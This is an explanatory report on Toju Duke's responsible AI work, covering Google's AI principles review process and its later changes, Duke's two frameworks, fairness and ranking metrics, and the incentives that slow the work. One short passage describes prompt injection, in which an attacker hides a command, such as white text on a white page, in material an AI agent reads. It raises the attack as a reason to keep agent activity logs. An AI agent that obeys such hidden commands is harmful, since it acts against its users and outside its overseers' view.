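# Toju Duke on putting responsible AI into practice in large technology companies

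## Duke's work at Google and how the company applied its AI principles

Toju Duke is an author and adviser on responsible AI who worked at Google for ten years, finally as a programme manager in its research division. Responsible AI means finding and reducing the harms of an AI system at every stage from design to use. Duke left Google in 2023 and has since published two books on how organisations can practise responsible AI.

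Companies that take up responsible AI often begin by writing AI principles, which state what their AI should achieve and which uses they will avoid. Google published its principles in 2018. They set out seven objectives, including to "avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias", and named four kinds of application that Google would not build. Engineers cannot act on an objective that broad until someone has worked out what it requires at each stage of the machine-learning life cycle. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) divides the cycle into defining the problem, preparing data, training the model, evaluating it, building it into a product and monitoring it there.

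In 2021, Duke gave Silicon Republic the example of mortgage software. Some developers had built lending tools on biased datasets suggesting that people from certain postcodes could not afford a home loan, which led to more rejections and smaller loans for people from poorer backgrounds. A team could have found the bias while evaluating the model by comparing approval rates between groups. After release, rejected applicants may be the first to notice it.

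Duke was a programme manager, the kind of job that involves getting such checks into the schedules of many teams at once. Programme managers coordinate work across several teams, usually without authority over their staff.

### From advertising products to responsible AI

Duke came to Google from outside engineering. In Future Medicine's *Responsible AI an interview with Toju Duke* (2023), Duke describes earning a degree in sociology and political science in Nigeria and working as a secretary at a non-profit organisation, then completing a master's degree in the UK and spending a couple of years in marketing. At Google, Duke was first a specialist on advertising products and later the product lead for Google Travel in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

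A training course on machine learning changed the direction of Duke's work. In a 2026 podcast interview with Valeriya Pilkevich, *Toju Duke on Why Responsible AI Is a Business Strategy*, Duke recalled being fascinated by software that works out its own output from a few instructions, then alarmed by how inaccurate output was affecting people from underrepresented groups. Duke was worried partly because of the scale of AI. A shop can take a faulty product off the shelf, but Duke believes nobody can undo the damage once an AI system is released.

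Duke was volunteering for Women in AI Ireland and leading a group of professionals who worked on AI problems affecting people of colour. Duke told Silicon Republic that this experience gave the confidence to ask to join Google's responsible AI team. At first, Duke spent a fifth of working time with the team, alongside the Travel job. Google has long let employees spend 20% of their hours on a project of their choice if their manager agrees. Duke then took a six-month full-time assignment and stayed in Google Research as a programme manager until 2023.

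Sources disagree on how long this last period was. Duke said two years, both to Future Medicine in 2023 and to Pilkevich in 2026, but Pilkevich's introduction to the same episode gives three. Speakers Associates' *Toju Duke*, an agency biography, also gives "final three years". The longer figure may include the part-time months. Duke's own figure is safer for the programme manager's post.

Sources agree more closely on what the job involved. In 2021 it meant spreading responsible AI practices, tools and processes among Google's product teams in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By September 2022, according to Metacast's *007* (2022), Duke was designing programmes to help product and research teams develop and adopt responsible AI frameworks, with a focus on large language models (systems that learn from huge quantities of text to produce text) and other generative models. Duke's SpeakerHub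 profile lists the papers on LaMDA, PaLM and GLaM, three of Google's language models from those years, among its publications. These sources establish Duke's field of work, but not which programmes Duke ran or which products changed because of them.

A job like this depends on persuasion. Product teams have their own managers and launch dates, and a programme manager from the research division can offer them a test or a template but can't make them use it. Google's documents from the period contain a good deal of coaxing. The company "encouraged" all employees to engage with its reviews, and one of its arguments to engineers was that early checks could save them from "burning engineering cycles" on repairs after launch. Some of the work was also voluntary. In 2022, Google counted 423 employees in 98 offices who were advising on the principles in their 20% time. An undated Google job advert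 lists building awareness of the principles among the duties even of people who carried out the reviews.

### How Google reviewed a project

A principles review is an internal check of a product or research project against Google's AI principles. The account that follows is Google's own description of the process. Duke does not describe a review in the interviews. The central Responsible Innovation team handled the reviews, while responsible AI staff in the research division, where Duke worked, supplied studies, tools and technical fixes.

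*The AI Principles Review Process*, a one-page summary from Google, describes two ways a project could enter review. Any team could ask for advice, and reviewers also monitored new research papers, product ideas and other projects. By 2022, requests came mainly through an internal hub, where employees could also read past cases.

The reviewers then identified the principles at stake and analysed the likely benefits and harms. They used earlier decisions, such as those on face recognition, as precedents. Specialists in privacy, security or fairness joined when a case needed them. In 2022 the central team adopted a fuller risk assessment framework, which defines risk as the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Reviewers start from inherent risk, the risk before safeguards are added, and also weigh the harm of not launching. Google gives the example of a tool that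 helps specialists diagnose disease, where reviewers weigh concerns about fairness or privacy against the harm to patients who would go without it. Stereotyping has no natural unit of measurement, so the formula is probably better understood as a way to organise a discussion than as a calculation.

Before deciding, reviewers could recommend technical tests, consult outside advisers such as human rights experts, and propose changes. They could then approve the project, approve it with recommendations, require the team to rework it more thoroughly, or decide not to pursue it. Most projects passed on condition that the team applied the reviewers' suggestions. For datasets and models, the usual condition was a data card or model card, a short standard document that describes what the dataset or model is, how it was made and where it fails.

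Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes three tiers of review, with harder cases passed upwards. Specialists inside the product teams formed the first tier. The second consisted of the Responsible Innovation team and committees for particular businesses, such as Health and Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other companies. One of the Cloud committees judged custom projects for individual customers, and its four senior members had to agree unanimously on any decision. The top tier was the Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating committee of senior executives that took the most complex cases and those likely to set a precedent.

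Google's best-documented refusal under its AI principles concerned credit scoring. In 2019, Cloud's product committee considered tools for assessing creditworthiness and concluded that a product built with the technology and data then available could disadvantage people by gender or race. The committee reached the same conclusion when it reviewed the question in mid-2020. Meanwhile, the committee for custom projects was rejecting many individual proposals of the same kind, and those decisions led Cloud to pause all custom work on creditworthiness.

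The review of Imagen and Parti, two models that generate pictures from written descriptions, was more complicated. Reviewers saw that unrestricted generation of human images would allow deepfakes, pornography and harmful stereotypes, so Google at first blocked all pictures of people, even in internal tests. Internal users complained, partly because rival models had no such block. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic images of human faces and checked whether an existing classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, could pick out the photorealistic ones. It could, so they allowed pictures of people without photorealistic faces. This addressed part of the deepfake problem but not the stereotypes, for which researchers had few established measures. Early assessments found that Imagen tended to produce people with lighter skin and to match professions with Western gender stereotypes,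 and Google decided not to release it at that time.

Google's executive council considered language models, which were Duke's area. In 2021 it let research on them continue "cautiously" but ruled that Google should not launch any without a full AI principles review. LaMDA, a conversational model, had gone through eleven reviews by the end of 2022.

Six months after announcing its AI principles, Google reported that it had done more than 100 reviews, most of them of projects that already fitted the principles, and had decided to hold off on a "small number" of product uses. For 2022 it reported "hundreds" of reviews. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) puts the 2023 figure above 500, more than double the year before, and adds that all generative AI projects were now reviewed. Because these totals do not separate approvals from refusals, they indicate how busy the reviewers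 were but are only weak evidence of how often they changed the outcome.

At least one very sensitive project never went through the review process. A Google spokesperson confirmed to Business Insider in 2018 that Project Dragonfly, a censored search product for China, had not been reviewed. Google had only just announced the formal review structure, which partly excuses the omission. But the same article mentions reports that executives had excluded legal and security staff from deliberations on Dragonfly, and a review committee can do little about a project that senior people keep from it.

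### Changes since Duke left

Google had already moved the central review team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity in 2022. In 2024 it made a larger change, dividing its responsibility staff between two organisations. In *Building for our AI future*, a note to employees, chief executive Sundar Pichai announced that the responsible AI teams in Google Research, Duke's former division, would join Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into Trust and Safety, the department that deals with abuse and harmful content. Pichai said the changes would make accountability clearer. The note does not mention the Responsible Innovation team by name, so it does not show how many of that team's reviewers stayed together.

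The principles themselves changed in February 2025. Google replaced the seven objectives with three themes (bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaboration) and deleted the list of excluded uses. That list had ruled out:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury"
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
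- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

Google replaced it with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, meant to align AI with what users want, the company's duties to society, and generally accepted standards of human rights and international law. The new wording therefore keeps international law and human rights as standards to align with. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) also retains the weighing of benefits against risks. However, the new wording has no counterpart to the specific exclusions for weapons and surveillance.

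The change gives reviewers weaker grounds for objecting to a project. Under the old text, they could cite a forbidden category, and in 2022 the Responsible Innovation team was piloting a three-step guide to decide when a use of AI counted as forbidden surveillance. Under the new text, reviewers have to strike a balance, with no forbidden categories to cite. Google had always reserved the right to amend the list. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, defended the revision by citing global competition for AI leadership in an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape", the Jersey Evening Post reported, and argued that democracies should lead in AI development.

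According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), Google made a deal with the Pentagon in April 2026 that lets the US military use its technology, and several employees have said publicly that they resigned over it. Google's old list of excluded uses might not have prevented the deal, because it ruled out weapons but not military customers, though it would have given the objectors a company text to cite.

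Google still reviews its AI work, but in a different form. The 2025 report describes fixed launch requirements that vary by product. For example, an application that generates audio or video must include a reliable way to mark its output as AI-made. Executives with expertise in responsible AI study the test results and remaining risks before deciding whether to launch. According to Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves new models, while applications built on them go through central expert risk reviews and several forums of their own. The AGI Futures Council brings together senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, to advise on the long-term risks and opportunities of artificial general intelligence. Reviews now depend less on teams choosing to come forward than they did in 2021. That should make a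 programme manager's persuasion less necessary at launch, though a check at launch comes late in the life cycle.

DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported the most recent change in late August: Google was moving an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some inside the company feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also raises a concern about access. Pichai had justified the 2024 move by the need to be close to the people who build the models, but this move takes the team further from them.

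## From principles to engineering tasks: Duke's two frameworks

Each of Duke's two books sets out a framework for turning principles into engineering tasks. *Building Responsible AI Algorithms* (2023) follows the machine-learning life cycle from defining the problem to deployment. Duke wrote *Responsible AI in Practice* (2025) with Paolo Giudici, a statistician at the University of Pavia who develops ways to measure the risks of AI models. Duke told Pilkevich that the first book is non-technical and the second is a "deep dive" into hands-on practice.

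### The ten parts of the 2023 framework

In the 2023 interview with Future Medicine, Duke divided the framework into ten parts and gave tasks or techniques for each. Duke mostly did not say when a team should do each task or what it should write down, so the last two columns below are inferences from the tasks. Duke also did not say which team should be responsible for any of the ten parts.

| Part | Task | Stage | Record |
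|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Understand your own role and the risks; review failures without blame | All stages, and after a failure | Post-mortem report |
| AI principles | Decide which applications to build and which to avoid | Defining the problem | Written principles and a decision on the project |
| Data | Check accuracy, quality, copyright and other legal duties | Preparing data | Data audit |
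| Fairness | Choose protected attributes and fairness metrics, then test the model | Evaluation | Results for each group |
| Safety | Run safety benchmarks and adversarial tests; build guardrails | Evaluation | List of unsafe outputs and fixes |
| Human in the loop | Have a diverse group of people label data under a written policy | Preparing data and training | Labelling policy and labels |
| Explainability | Document and register datasets and models | Preparing data to release | Data cards and model cards |
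| Privacy | Protect personal data, for example with differential privacy | Preparing data and training | Privacy settings |
| Robustness | Train the model to withstand attacks | Training and evaluation | Results of attack tests |
| Ethics | Consider energy use and the pay and mental health of data workers | All stages | Energy estimates and labour terms |

Some of these parts are much closer to engineering than others. For safety, Duke recommends adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output. Testers of a chatbot might pose as a user in despair and check whether it encourages self-harm. Duke's chapter *Safety* covers emotional and mental danger as well as physical danger, so this counts as a safety test. In *A walkthrough on Responsible AI Frameworks and Case Studies*, a talk for software developers, Duke also recommended safety classifiers,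 programs that screen content for harm. Robustness calls for adversarial training, in which developers add examples of attacks to the training data so that the model learns to resist them.

A team still has decisions to make after it has picked a privacy technique. Differential privacy, for example, adds random noise to a calculation so that the result reveals little about any one person. Formally, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger protection but more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. A plan to use differential privacy is therefore incomplete until someone chooses ε.

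Duke's advice on explainability is weaker. Duke says nobody can decipher how "black box" models reach their decisions, and suggests documenting and registering datasets and models as one way to help. According to Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, model documentation grew out of earlier work on documenting data and covers design decisions and performance, among other things. That information is useful to an auditor. A model card can show that a hiring model performs badly for older applicants, for example, but explaining why the model rejected a particular applicant takes other methods.

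The human-in-the-loop and ethics parts both concern annotators, who label data so that a model can learn what a company considers harmful. Their ratings can also steer the model's training directly, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Duke wants the annotators to be a diverse group, and says that they often receive extremely low pay and that most of them suffer from post-traumatic stress after seeing too much toxic content. The contract with a labelling company thus affects both the quality of the safety data and the annotators' welfare, though safety engineers may never see the contract.

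The list dates from before companies widely deployed AI agents, which carry out a series of actions for a user. In 2026 Duke told Pilkevich that companies need a log of each agent's activity, including the websites it visited and the steps it took towards its goal. Duke was worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in material that the agent reads, for example in white text on a white page. A model card written at launch would not show that an agent had later followed such a command.

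### Reviewing failures without blame

A blameless post-mortem reviews a failure to find its causes, not to assign blame. Google's engineers hold these reviews when computer services break down. Google's *Postmortem Culture* warns that incidents may "recur ad infinitum" without a formal way of learning from them. A blogger's summary of the chapter, *SRE book notes*, adds rules to define beforehand which incidents require a post-mortem and to assume that everyone involved had good intentions. People who fear punishment may leave out details that would explain the failure.

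In a blameless review of the biased mortgage software that Duke described to Silicon Republic, reviewers would ask why nobody compared approval rates between postcodes and spend little time on who approved the dataset. They would then assign someone to add that comparison to the release tests.

Google reports in its workbook for reliability engineers that a truly blameless culture leads to more reliable systems. It bases this on its own experience with services whose failures are usually obvious. Biased lending software may run smoothly for years while turning down people who should have received loans. A company therefore has to define unequal results as an incident before anyone will hold a post-mortem on them.

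Even a detailed review of a failure can leave out some of its causes. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of people. Duke gave Pilkevich the example of a black man shown as the first pope, and thought the team had tried to reduce one bias and created another. Google's published explanation traced the failure to flawed tuning for diversity. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* calls this a "partial model" of a good response, because a fuller review might also have considered competitive pressure to launch and incentives that discouraged cautious testing. Managers' decisions can also be causes, and a review can examine them without looking for someone to punish.

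Even when no one is blamed, someone still has to act on the findings. Duke's chapter *Responsibility* defines being responsible as "carrying out a duty or job that you're charged with". In a company, that means assigning each task to a particular person or team, which the ten-part list leaves to the reader.

### Why "be fair" is not yet a task

Duke's chapter on fairness, in O'Reilly's preview, opens with a recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped in 2018. Amazon had trained it on ten years of applications, mostly from men, and found that it was biased against women. Duke recommends that teams understand the different fairness metrics and test their models against them. A hypothetical example shows why this involves more than running a test.

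A company uses a model to shortlist job applicants from two groups of 100 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 40 | 25 |
| Selected applicants | 30 | 18 |
| Selected applicants who are qualified | 24 | 15 |
| Selection rate | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Share of unqualified applicants selected | 0.10 | 0.04 |

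Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, and the model clearly fails it. Equal opportunity requires qualified people to have the same chance of selection in each group, and the model meets this exactly, at 0.60. Equalised odds also requires unqualified people to have the same chance in each group, and the model fails it. Predictive parity requires the same share of selected people to be qualified in each group, and the model comes close.

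The company cannot fix this by satisfying every metric at once. In each group, the selection rate times the share of selected people who are qualified must equal the share of applicants who are qualified times their chance of selection. For group A, both products are 0.24. If the company now selects 30 people from group B and keeps the chance for qualified applicants at 0.60, only 15 of the 30 (50%) will be qualified, compared with 80% of those selected from group A. If it instead selects all 25 qualified people in group B plus five others, 25 of the 30 will be qualified, but qualified people in group B are then certain to be selected, while those in group A still have a 0.60 chance.

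Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, note that when groups differ in their underlying rates, meeting one fairness criterion can make another mathematically impossible to meet. They also point out that most fairness metrics depend on the cutoff for a positive decision. If the company invites 40 people from group A instead of 30, its fairness figures may change even though the model is the same.

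The metric the company should use depends partly on why group B has fewer qualified applicants. If past managers underrated people from group B, and the company used their ratings to decide who counts as qualified, that bias won't show up in the equal rates of 0.60. Equal opportunity is also hard to calculate. Atif and Giudici note that lenders usually learn about repayment only from the applicants they accept. An employer similarly never sees how rejected applicants would have done the job, so it needs some independent assessment of them first.

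### What SAFE-HAI adds

The framework in the 2025 book is SAFE-HAI, short for "Safe Human-centered AI". According to the publisher's description, it includes a taxonomy of risks drawn from real cases and a scoring rubric for identifying and reducing them. The book separates technical risks, which it calls internal to an organisation, from external, ethical ones. The technical category covers accuracy, robustness and security, and explainability, while the ethical category covers fairness and human rights, privacy, sustainability and human-centred AI. A chapter on governance processes and a case study follow.

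The 2023 list had no separate part for accuracy, although an inaccurate medical model can harm patients even if it treats every group alike. The book also introduces methods that go beyond documentation, such as Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction among its inputs according to how much each contributed. A lender could use them to see how much an applicant's income affected the result.

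The division between technical and ethical risks is not firm. In *A statistical package for safe artificial intelligence* (2025), Golnoosh Babaei and Giudici classify explainability as ethical and sustainability as technical, while the book has them the other way round. Part of the reason may be that Giudici's earlier papers use "sustainability" to mean a model's resistance to extreme events and cyber attacks. A reader who knows Duke's concern about energy use could easily misread a sustainability score from those papers. If a company gives technical risks to engineers and ethical risks to lawyers, the way it classifies explainability will also determine which group works on it.

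### How Rank Graduation Accuracy works

One of the book's metrics is Rank Graduation Accuracy (RGA), which measures how well a model ranks cases. Giudici and Raffinetti (2024), in *RGA*, base it on the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show inequality by lining people up from poorest to richest and plotting their cumulative share of total income. For RGA, the statistician draws three such curves from the true outcomes, one with the outcomes in the correct order, one in reverse order and one in the order the model predicted. The score is the area between the reverse curve and the model's curve, divided by the area between the reverse curve and the correct one.

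A small case makes this easier to follow. Four people have true outcomes of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the model gives them ranks 1, 3, 2 and 4, so it has swapped the middle two. Giudici and Raffinetti's shorter formula multiplies each outcome by its position in the line and adds the results:

- Model's order: (1 × 1) + (2 × 3) + (3 × 2) + (4 × 4) = 29
- Correct order: (1 × 1) + (2 × 2) + (3 × 3) + (4 × 4) = 30
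- Reverse order: (1 × 4) + (2 × 3) + (3 × 2) + (4 × 1) = 20

RGA = (29 − 20) / (30 − 20) = 0.9.

*On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* (Auricchio, Bernardelli and colleagues, 2025) gives a version that starts from the model's error and produces the same answer. The running totals are 1, 4, 6, 10 in the model's order, 1, 3, 6, 10 in the correct order and 4, 7, 9, 10 in reverse. The model's totals differ from the correct ones by 1 altogether, and the reversed totals differ from them by 10, so the score is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

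RGA is 1 for a perfect order, about 0.5 for a random one and 0 for a reversed one. For yes-or-no outcomes, it equals the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well a model separates the two outcomes. Its main advantage is that a team can use the same method for yes-or-no answers, ordered categories and amounts of money.

The disadvantage is that RGA ignores how far the predictions are from the actual values. A model that predicted 10, 30, 20 and 40 for the four people would also score 0.9. Babaei and Giudici (2025), in *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence*, used a model to predict salary growth for a bank's employees. Its RGA was 0.89, but its R², the share of the variation in actual values that the predictions explain, was only 0.40. When they tested robustness by swapping the top and bottom 5% of the input data, the rank-based score was 0.76 and the R²-based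 score was 0.04, so a team could honestly report either number and give readers opposite impressions of the model.

Babaei and Giudici's fairness score needs even more care, because it shows only whether the model predicts about equally well for women and men. They calculate R² separately for each group, find a difference of 0.028, and conclude that the model has little bias. But if the bank had always given women smaller rises, a model that predicted those rises correctly could get a perfect score. In the same experiment, gender was the second most influential input after education, which Babaei and Giudici themselves take as a sign of some bias in salary growth.

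Giudici has continued to change the fairness measure since the book appeared. Atif and Giudici (2026) write that fairness "remains less formalized" than the other rank-based measures, and propose a new fairness metric that checks whether prediction errors fall more heavily on some groups. They tested it on American mortgage data with four kinds of model and found a statistically significant disparity in all four. The new metric also ranked the models differently from the older fairness criteria. Their method is for models that do not use race as an input, but they warn that income, collateral and neighbourhood data can carry much of the same information as race, which is the problem in Duke's postcode example.

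### Who can stop a release

Scores are most useful for comparisons, such as choosing between two models or checking whether a model has become less accurate since launch. To decide whether to release a model, a team also needs a threshold, and Babaei and Giudici propose setting one with a statistical test. At the usual 5% level, the team would escalate the problem if the test statistic were beyond 1.96. The test indicates whether a difference is likely to be due to chance, but someone still has to judge how much harm is acceptable. With millions of loan applications, even a trivial difference will exceed the threshold, while a serious one may fall short of it in a small company's hiring data.

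Babaei and Giudici also suggest treating one minus a score as the likelihood of a risk. In the four-person example, that likelihood would be 0.1. But 0.1 measures how badly the model ordered four outcomes, and it provides very little information about how likely anyone is to be harmed.

Their paper is more helpful on responsibility, where it fills much of the gap in Duke's 2023 list. Following an international standard for AI risk management, they assign each task to particular staff and a stage of the life cycle. Data scientists calculate the scores during development, a validation team applies the thresholds before deployment, and an operations team tracks the results afterwards. Another column lists who "escalates/rolls back", which at deployment is an "AI ethics board, compliance lead, or IT security head".

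This still doesn't settle who decides when people disagree. Escalating a concern is much easier than withdrawing a product, and the three offices may have very different standing in a company. If the compliance lead wants to delay a launch and the head of the product does not, the company needs a rule for whose decision stands, because a better metric doesn't give either of them the power to decide. Google Cloud's committee for custom projects had such a rule, which required its members to agree unanimously. In its description of the 2025 book, the publisher promises guidelines for implementing AI governance but doesn't say who should have the power to stop a release. Lorenn Ruster, who reviewed research on responsible AI practice, lists "power to act" among four common barriers to it.

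### Whether the frameworks reduce harm

There appears to be no published trial showing that either framework reduces harm. A convincing trial might give one of the frameworks to some product teams and not to others, then compare the problems their users had over the following year. Giudici's papers show that the metrics can detect differences in data on bank employees and mortgage applicants, but they do not follow a company that changed a product because of a score. Babaei and Giudici name their focus on tabular data and finance as their study's main limitation. They think the method could apply to text, but leave generative AI, which was Duke's main field at Google, to further research.

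Speakers Associates advertises that the framework Duke teaches is the one Duke ran at Google, but Duke did not make that claim to Future Medicine. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the SAFE metrics, but with a disclaimer that the OECD has not vetted or endorsed the tools in it.

The lack of evidence is common across the field. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025), a review of tools, says that empirically proven methods for responsible AI (RAI) are lacking and that people often don't know when a given tool is appropriate. Studies of individual tools may also be too favourable. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that practitioners who already care about responsible AI are more likely to volunteer for them. A fair test of Duke's frameworks would need to include engineers who wouldn't volunteer.

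## Why the work stalls: incentives, late discovery and missing methods

Duke has given two rather different explanations of why AI systems keep harming people. In 2021, while still at Google, Duke told Silicon Republic about three difficulties: biased data, wrong labels and a lack of trust in AI. The example of wrong labels was Tiny Images, a dataset from MIT and New York University that its makers withdrew in 2020 because of its racist and sexist labels. Duke also praised Google's support for "thoughtful regulation". In 2026, three years after leaving Google, Duke told Pilkevich that companies neglect bias because fixing it costs a lot, earns little and won't help them win the "AI arms race", and because no regulation forces them to act.

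An employee talking to a news site has good reason not to discuss the employer's motives, so the later account may just be franker. The industry had also changed, as OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its rivals hurried to catch up. Duke was already talking about cost and profit in The Record's interview *Trying to wring the bias out of AI algorithms*, published almost five years after a 2019 report on face recognition, but first blamed development teams that were "literally 90% white men". The 2021 and 2026 accounts are compatible, because bad data explains how a model becomes biased and incentives may explain why a company that knows about the bias doesn't fix it.

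### The incentive argument

Duke's argument to Pilkevich has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Bias harms a minority of a company's users.
2. Repairing it takes money, staff and research.
3. The repair brings in little revenue.
4. No law compels the company to do it.
5. The company therefore gives it low priority.

Duke's clearest example is a proposal at Google to build a more representative set of images. Duke says Google turned it down because it would have cost over $1 million and the use case "wasn't that huge". Duke is the only source for this and doesn't name or date the project. A million dollars is a small sum for Google, so the refusal suggests managers expected very little benefit or had other doubts that Duke did not mention.

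The premise about minorities fits Google Photos, which labelled Black people as gorillas. Duke dates this to 2016, but Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, gives 2015. Duke is right about what followed. Three years later, Google said it had not fixed the underlying technology and had instead removed all results for "gorilla", "chimp" and "monkey".

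Amazon's recruitment tool fits this premise poorly, because women are not a small minority of job applicants and applicants aren't Amazon's customers. (Duke told The Record that the tool "always dropped" women's CVs, a stronger claim than the one in Duke's book.) The premise would be more accurate if it said that bias often harms people the company doesn't depend on for money. That would also cover the people Duke wants to photograph in remote parts of the global South, who are numerous but buy little from Google.

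A harm can be severe even if it affects few people. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025), four of whose five authors worked at Google, recommends the test in the United Nations' principles on business and human rights. The test is based on how many people a harm affects, how grave it is and whether anyone can put it right. By this test, a wrongful arrest after a false face match is serious even if it is rare. Google's 2022 formula, which multiplies magnitude by likelihood and frequency, would give the same arrest a low score unless reviewers rated its magnitude very high.

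Duke's second premise, about cost, is easier to accept. Duke now runs Diverse AI, a non-profit that plans to pay local photographers to record people who are missing from existing datasets. According to Martechvibe's *Giving Agents 100% Autonomy Will Only Lead to Failure*, the non-profit has released 14,000 images and is working on a set of 6.8 million from 34 countries in Africa and Asia. Duke told Pilkevich that Diverse AI does not have the money for this. Synthetic images would be cheaper, but Duke told The Record that they too are "a bit cost heavy". Google avoided the cost of repair by deleting labels, and Amazon by shutting its tool down. Removing a faulty feature stops the harm and is usually much cheaper than fixing it.

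Duke has contradicted the premise about revenue, telling Silicon Republic in 2021 that ethical frameworks should raise a company's profits in the long run. Duke later gave Martechvibe the example of an algorithm that advertises expensive trainers to a young white man in a wealthy area but never to a young Black woman, because its data on her neighbourhood is out of date. Checking for this would bring the advertiser more sales. Unlike the advertiser, who can count those sales, the developer of a general-purpose model may never be able to trace any income to a fairer dataset.

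Such a benefit is hard to prove. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. One had been an intern at a company that made its money from user engagement. The intern's job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. The intern never saw any that was concrete enough, and without that proof the company carried on as before.

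### What the law requires

Duke's claim that no law compels companies to act is too strong, since many countries already ban discrimination in hiring and lending. But a legal duty does not guarantee the work gets done. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners. The few that looked at finance, human resources and healthcare, where such laws apply, found that organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it.

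The EU's AI Act sets more specific duties for "high-risk" systems. According to Euronews (2025), these systems include software that analyses CVs or assesses loan applications, so the duties would apply to a tool like Amazon's and to the mortgage software in Duke's 2021 example. They would probably not apply to a photo app that gives people insulting labels.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them with an amendment that, according to the law firm Cooley, came into force on 27 July 2026. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Duke was therefore right to tell Pilkevich that the EU was enforcing only parts of the Act. A company that sells CV-screening software still has about a year before the high-risk rules apply.

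The same amendment may make bias easier to detect. A company needs to know people's ethnicity to compare how a model treats different ethnic groups, but data protection law restricts the use of that data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment extends the legal basis for processing some data to detect bias.

The delay could still make it harder for responsible AI staff to win managers' support. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners often get this support by pointing to existing or future regulation, and a deadline in late 2027 is less persuasive than one next month.

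### How low priority affects the people doing the work

The Bloomberg investigation contains unusually direct evidence of how Google ranked different harms. In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared, Google's AI governance lead, Jen Gennai, told the group responsible for upholding its AI principles that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored products on their readiness for release, and Gennai said a fairness score of "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch, while engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety. Children are also a minority of users, so the number of people affected can't fully explain the difference. The legal and public consequences of failing on child safety probably explain more of it.

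Eighteen current and former Google workers told Bloomberg that the company had instructed staff responsible for the safety and ethics of new products not to get in the way of its generative AI tools. One former employee said working on fairness had counted against them in a performance review. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams. Duke left Google that year but does not describe such pressure in the interviews.

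Other companies were cutting or breaking up their ethics teams at about the same time. Bove (2023) reported in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* that Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team and that Meta had disbanded a Responsible Innovation team of around two dozen people. Meta said it had moved most of the team into product groups, and Microsoft said it still had "hundreds" of people working on AI ethics. Staff inside a product group may hear about problems sooner but may find it harder to oppose their own manager's launch.

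Ali and colleagues describe how this happens day to day. Product managers controlled the time and money, and resisted advice that would delay a launch. Companies rewarded staff for meeting numerical targets. Engineers offered a fairness test would ask what score they had to reach, and often there was no clear answer. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on, and the intern had three bosses in three months. Some interviewees coped by avoiding the word "fairness" and offering to help teams make a better product, much as a programme manager without authority might.

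Ali and colleagues conducted the interviews around the time Duke was leaving Google, and their sample was far from random. They contacted over 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The sample may overrepresent people with complaints and miss those who had the most to lose by talking.

Newer research suggests that the problem has lasted. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, including some from 2024 and 2025, mention that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Start-ups have even more trouble finding time for it than large companies. For the doctoral study *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners and also found organisations putting speed ahead of ethical reflection. There is a lot of testimony, but it does not measure how many companies neglect the work.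 Of the reviewed studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

Deng and colleagues also found improvements that Duke's account leaves out. Earlier studies mostly describe individuals improvising. In studies published since 2023, more companies have specialist staff and regular fairness tests, and some practitioners' performance targets include good documentation.

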